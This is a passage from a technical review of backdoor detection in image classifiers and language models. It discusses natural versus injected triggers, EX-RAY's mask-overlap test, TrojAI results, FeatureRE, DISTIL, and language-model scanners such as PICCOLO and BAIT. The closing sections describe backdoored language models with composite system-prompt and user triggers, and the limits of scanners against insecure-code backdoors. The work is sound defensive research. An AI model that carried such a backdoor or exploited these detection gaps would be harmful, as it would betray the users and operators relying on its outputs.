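Later tests disagree about how hard the backdoor is to remove. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) found it difficult in *DECK*, which shares Yingqi Liu and Siyuan Cheng with the DFST paper. In one CIFAR-10 model, fine-tuning on clean data left the attack's success rate above 60%. A method that prunes suspicious neurons left it between 20.7% and 96.1% in four such models. Xu and Koffas, using a different network on the same data, reduced it from 100% to 2.1% with fine-tuning and to 3.7% with the same pruning method. They used about 1% of the training data, while Tao and colleagues used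 5%, so more data doesn't explain their better results. The strength of the backdoor may depend a good deal on how each team trained it.

More detoxification also did not reliably make the backdoor harder to remove. Tao and colleagues used ABS to reconstruct a filter-like trigger and then trained the model to ignore it. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack's success rate after this defence was 33.8% when the backdoor had been trained with one round of detoxification and 66.7% with three, as the DFST paper suggests. On another network, it fell from 84.1% with one round to 37.8% with three.

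DECK trains a model to resist style-like changes in general, and it reduced the attack's success rate to between 2.0% and 14.2% in all eight DFST models. It does not try to establish whether anyone planted a backdoor, because Tao and colleagues found similar triggers in clean models. A shift in colour tone made a normally trained ImageNet classifier label 96% of the test pictures of one kind of fish as a bird, although they still looked like fish. A scanner that could search for styles would find that trigger too.

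## Telling an injected trigger from a natural one

A natural trigger makes a model mislabel many inputs of one class as another, although nobody trained the model to respond to it. It works because it contains features that normally distinguish the two classes. An injected trigger can have the same effect, but only because an attacker trained the model to respond to it. Liu and colleagues found a natural trigger in a clean ImageNet model from a public collection. A 25 × 25 pixel patch in the corner of a photograph made the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, which are small sparrows. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak, and covers just over 1% of a standard 224 × 224 picture.

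If a detector finds an injected trigger, somebody has tampered with the model, which is a good reason not to use it. A natural trigger may only mean that two birds look alike or that the training data was unbalanced. Natural triggers also seem harder to remove. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored models to ignore the triggers they had found. The average size of a working injected trigger rose from 19 to 97, while that of a natural one rose only from 26 to 60. An attacker could exploit a natural trigger too, as Reese and colleagues point out, so a model without an injected backdoor isn't necessarily safe.

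Natural triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in clean models. In the second TrojAI round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from injected ones. Some of these models had nearly identical classes. In one model, two of the road signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. The trigger ABS found for this pair resembled that symbol.

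Letting the scanner search for larger triggers makes it flag more clean models. The injected polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner with a low size limit misses some of them. But with the limit at 3,200 pixels, ABS could wrongly flag over 400 of the 552 clean models. With the limit at 900 pixels, it found 254 of the 276 polygon backdoors but still flagged 218 clean models. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 67% for calling every model clean.

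### How EX-RAY compares features

EX-RAY starts from a trigger that another scanner, such as ABS, has already inverted. It tests whether the trigger consists of the features that normally separate the victim class from the target class. It makes this comparison at a layer near the end of the network, because comparing the pictures directly would not work. Inverted triggers look like noise in clean and backdoored models alike, and a feature such as a beak can appear anywhere in a picture.

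Call the part of the network up to that layer g and the rest h. For a picture x, g(x) is a list of features, and h turns the list into a label. Take a picture x_V from the victim class V and a picture x_T from the target class T. EX-RAY looks for a mask M, with a 1 for each feature to exchange and a 0 for each feature to leave alone, such that

h(M · g(x_V) + (1 − M) · g(x_T)) = V

h((1 − M) · g(x_V) + M · g(x_T)) = T

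and M has as few 1s as possible. Under the first condition, copying the marked features from the victim picture into the target picture gives the label V. Under the second, copying them the other way gives T. Keeping the mask small leaves out features that do not matter. If exchanging two people's noses is enough to swap their names, the mask should not include their mouths.

Suppose a network has five features, with invented values of (4, 6, 9, 5, 1) for a hummingbird and (5, 6, 2, 4, 8) for a junco. Exchanging the third and fifth features changes the hummingbird's values to (4, 6, 2, 5, 8), which h labels "junco", and the junco's to (5, 6, 9, 4, 1), which h labels "hummingbird". If no smaller exchange swaps the labels, the mask is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1).

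A real layer has far too many features to try every mask, so EX-RAY allows values between 0 and 1, which mix the two pictures' features. It then minimizes

sum(M) + w₁ · ℓ₁ + w₂ · ℓ₂

where each loss ℓ is small when the corresponding condition holds. The weights are large while a condition fails and small once it holds, so the search first gets the labels right and then shrinks the mask. The search starts with every value at 1, because exchanging all the features always swaps the labels. To find one mask for two whole classes, EX-RAY pairs their pictures at random.

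It computes two masks in this way. M₁ separates ordinary victim pictures from ordinary target pictures. M₂ separates the victim pictures from the same pictures with the inverted trigger added. The trigger counts as natural if

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > 0.8 · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The left side adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature, so it measures how much the masks overlap. In the example, M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M₂ is (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 1.1 and the threshold is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the trigger is natural. If M₂ is (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0), the threshold is the same but the overlap is only 0.1. This trigger relies on something other than the difference between the birds, and one such trigger is enough for EX-RAY to report that the model has a backdoor.

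Because the masks are imprecise, EX-RAY runs a second test on any trigger that fails the overlap rule. It uses each mask in place of the other and classifies the trigger as natural if the labels still swap for more than 80% of the pictures.

In a clean model, a trigger can make a hummingbird look like a junco by hiding the hummingbird's distinctive features, without adding any from a junco. A one-sided M₁, which only has to meet the second condition of turning victims into targets, lists strong junco features and may omit the hidden ones. In that case the masks would not overlap, and EX-RAY would wrongly report a backdoor. Requiring juncos to turn into hummingbirds as well brings the hummingbird's features into the mask. In one clean TrojAI model, the two one-sided masks had a single entry in common, while the symmetric masks overlapped substantially. On six sets of TrojAI models, though,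 the symmetric version was only 0.4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the better of the two one-sided versions.

### Tests on composite backdoors

In their test on composite backdoors, Liu and colleagues scanned 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of the five datasets.

| Dataset | ABS: backdoored models flagged | ABS: clean models flagged | ABS with EX-RAY: backdoored models flagged | ABS with EX-RAY: clean models flagged |
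|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 12 | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15 | 7 | 19 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 13 | 17 | 3 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 12 | 4 | 19 | 5 |
| Total | 71 | 45 | 92 | 21 |

ABS combined with EX-RAY found 21 more backdoors than ABS alone, even though EX-RAY can only dismiss triggers. This is because Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers covering up to half the image in the combination, whereas ABS alone had the size limit that gave it the best accuracy. EX-RAY makes a wide search practical by discarding most of the natural triggers the search finds.

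Liu and colleagues tried several other scanners on the CIFAR-10 models. K-Arm, from the same Purdue group, inverts triggers but focuses on the most promising labels to save time. DeepInspect inverts triggers with a generative network. TABOR and NeuronInspect use techniques for explaining a network's decisions, and Meta Neural Analysis learns from example models, as ULP does.

| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged (of 20) | Clean models flagged (of 20) | Accuracy |
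|---|---|---|---|
| ABS with EX-RAY | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| K-Arm with EX-RAY | 16 | 6 | 75% |
| Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY | 14 | 4 | 75% |
| Meta Neural Analysis | 15 | 6 | 73% |
| Neural Cleanse | 7 | 3 | 60% |
| NeuronInspect | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| ABS | 16 | 13 | 58% |
| TABOR | 3 | 0 | 58% |
| K-Arm | 3 | 1 | 55% |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 19 | 53% |

With only 40 models, the gap between 85% and 73% could be chance. The improvement in all three scanners that EX-RAY assisted is more convincing. However, Liu and colleagues set the size limit separately for each attack, at half the image for composite backdoors and a quarter for reflections. A real defender couldn't do this because they wouldn't know which attack to expect.

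EX-RAY was less accurate against attackers who knew how it worked. However, Liu and colleagues argue that the strongest of these attacks either needed triggers too large to be meaningful or badly reduced the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

### What an alarm is worth

Half of the models in that test had backdoors. Among models that people download, the share is probably much lower. If it is 1 in 100, then at the rates above, scanning 10,000 models with ABS and EX-RAY would flag 92 of the 100 backdoored models and 2,079 (21%) of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 4% of the 2,171 alarms would be correct. With ABS alone, under 2% would be correct.

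A pass is more informative than an alarm. Of the 7,829 models that the scan does not flag, 8 have a backdoor, so passing lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. The scanner would have to flag fewer than 1% of clean models for half of its alarms to be true, and a test with 100 clean models is too small to establish a rate that low.

EX-RAY produced fewer false alarms on simpler triggers. In the second TrojAI round, ABS with EX-RAY found 198 of the 276 polygon backdoors and flagged 19 of the 552 clean models. At those rates, if 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, about 17% of alarms would be true. EX-RAY also dismissed 56 backdoors that ABS had caught. Results were similar for Instagram filters, the TrojAI triggers most like DFST's, where ABS with EX-RAY found 204 of 276 backdoors and raised 32 false alarms.

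### The TrojAI results

On the competition's hidden test models, EX-RAY raised the AUC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. ABS with EX-RAY ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3. The organizers had tried to suppress natural triggers in round 3 with adversarial training, which pushes classes further apart. As a result, ABS flagged fewer clean models, but it still flagged many when it searched for large triggers.

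The programme's final report contains conflicting statements about how far the programme solved the problem. Reese and colleagues write in one place that false positives "remained a persistent challenge throughout the program", and in another that the teams overcame the confusion between natural and injected triggers. They also list reliable ways to distinguish the two as a subject for future research, which suggests that the first statement is closer to the truth. Many detectors overfitted to the models of a particular round and were very sensitive to changes in training settings and trigger characteristics. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from a single team.

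### Inverting triggers in feature space

EX-RAY still needs another scanner to find a trigger first, and most scanners search for a patch or a simple filter. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, presented FeatureRE, which searches among the network's internal features instead. Its premise is that a trigger works whatever else is in the picture. Some internal features should therefore take nearly the same values in every picture with the trigger, while the others vary freely. If m marks those features and t holds their values, the pictures with the trigger lie in the region

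m · g(x) = m · t

which the paper calls a hyperplane.

FeatureRE trains a small image-changing network while searching for the mask m. The changed pictures must stay close to the originals, their marked features must vary little, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if fixing the marked features at t makes the model assign the target label to more than 80% of pictures. The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed pattern, because the network can change each picture differently.

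In the main tests, FeatureRE correctly classified an average of 93% of models as clean or backdoored. On CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per attack, its accuracy was 98% on patches, 93% on filters, 93% on WaNet's warping and 95% on an attack that generates a different trigger for each input. ABS scored 95%, 83%, 78% and 58% on the same attacks.

Wang, Mei and colleagues cite DFST as an example of a trigger that earlier methods cannot represent, but they tested neither DFST nor the composite attack. FeatureRE's good results on filters and warping are encouraging for DFST, but detoxification spreads the DFST trigger over many neurons, and a search limited to a small share of the features might miss it. FeatureRE seems less suited to composite triggers, because adding a second person to a photograph changes it far more than the method's closeness limit is meant to allow.

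### Searching with an image generator

Searches over pixels often end in adversarial noise, which fools clean models as well as backdoored ones. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, DISTIL nudges the image towards patterns that raise the target label's score and lower the source label's. It also adds some random noise to the classifier's input so that fragile patterns stop working. Because the generator mostly produces realistic images, the search has fewer meaningless solutions to find.

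The premise is that a backdoored model's shortcuts carry over to new pictures more strongly than a clean model's natural ones. DISTIL therefore adds the generated pattern δ to source-class pictures it has not used and averages

p_target(x + δ) − p_source(x + δ)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to each label. The highest average over all pairs of labels is the model's score. Mirzaei and colleagues describe the method as data-free, but that applies only to the search, since the score requires some clean pictures.

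DISTIL averaged 88.5% accuracy on eleven attacks from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, across three image datasets. That was about seven points above the next best method, but the comparison did not include EX-RAY. The attacks included WaNet and Liu's 2018 trojaning attack, but not DFST or the composite attack. On six TrojAI rounds, DISTIL averaged 81.4%, while the older K-Arm averaged 80.1% and scored higher in three of the rounds.

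DISTIL reached only 63.7% on object detectors, which were the most natural test of the composite attack. Reese and colleagues describe a specialised scanner, ODSCAN, that averaged 94% on 594 object detectors from TrojAI. But ODSCAN searches for polygon-shaped patches, so it doesn't cover triggers such as a person holding an umbrella overhead.

Easy tests may also partly explain the good averages. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that over 73% of defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. It repeated some evaluations with harder datasets and stealthier attacks, and the defences performed substantially worse. EX-RAY's composite test has the same weakness, since four of its five datasets consist of very small images.

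### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder with text because words, unlike pixels, can't change gradually, and because the defender usually doesn't know what text the attacker wants the model to produce. For text classifiers, the Purdue team's PICCOLO replaced each unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which an optimizer can adjust gradually. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and on two more recent attacks.

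Text also has natural triggers, comparable to the junco's beak. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text positive. The model is right to respond to the word, so a scanner has to exclude it from the search.

BAIT, a scanner for large language models, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT relies on the assumption that a backdoored model given an ordinary prompt and the first token (a word or part of one) of the target text will produce the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary after many different prompts. For most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If one token leads to the same continuation almost every time, BAIT reports that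 continuation as a backdoor's target.

Reese and colleagues describe a test on 125 language models in which BAIT's AUC averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and target together. Most of the backdoored models had a composite trigger, with one phrase in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and another in the user's message. BAIT did not have to account for this because it does not reconstruct the phrases. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites the same averages for 153 models and six types of attack. BAIT also had a perfect AUC in TrojAI's language-model rounds.

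Those backdoors all produced a fixed text, such as a slogan or command. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code could produce different code for every request, and BAIT would then have no single continuation to find.
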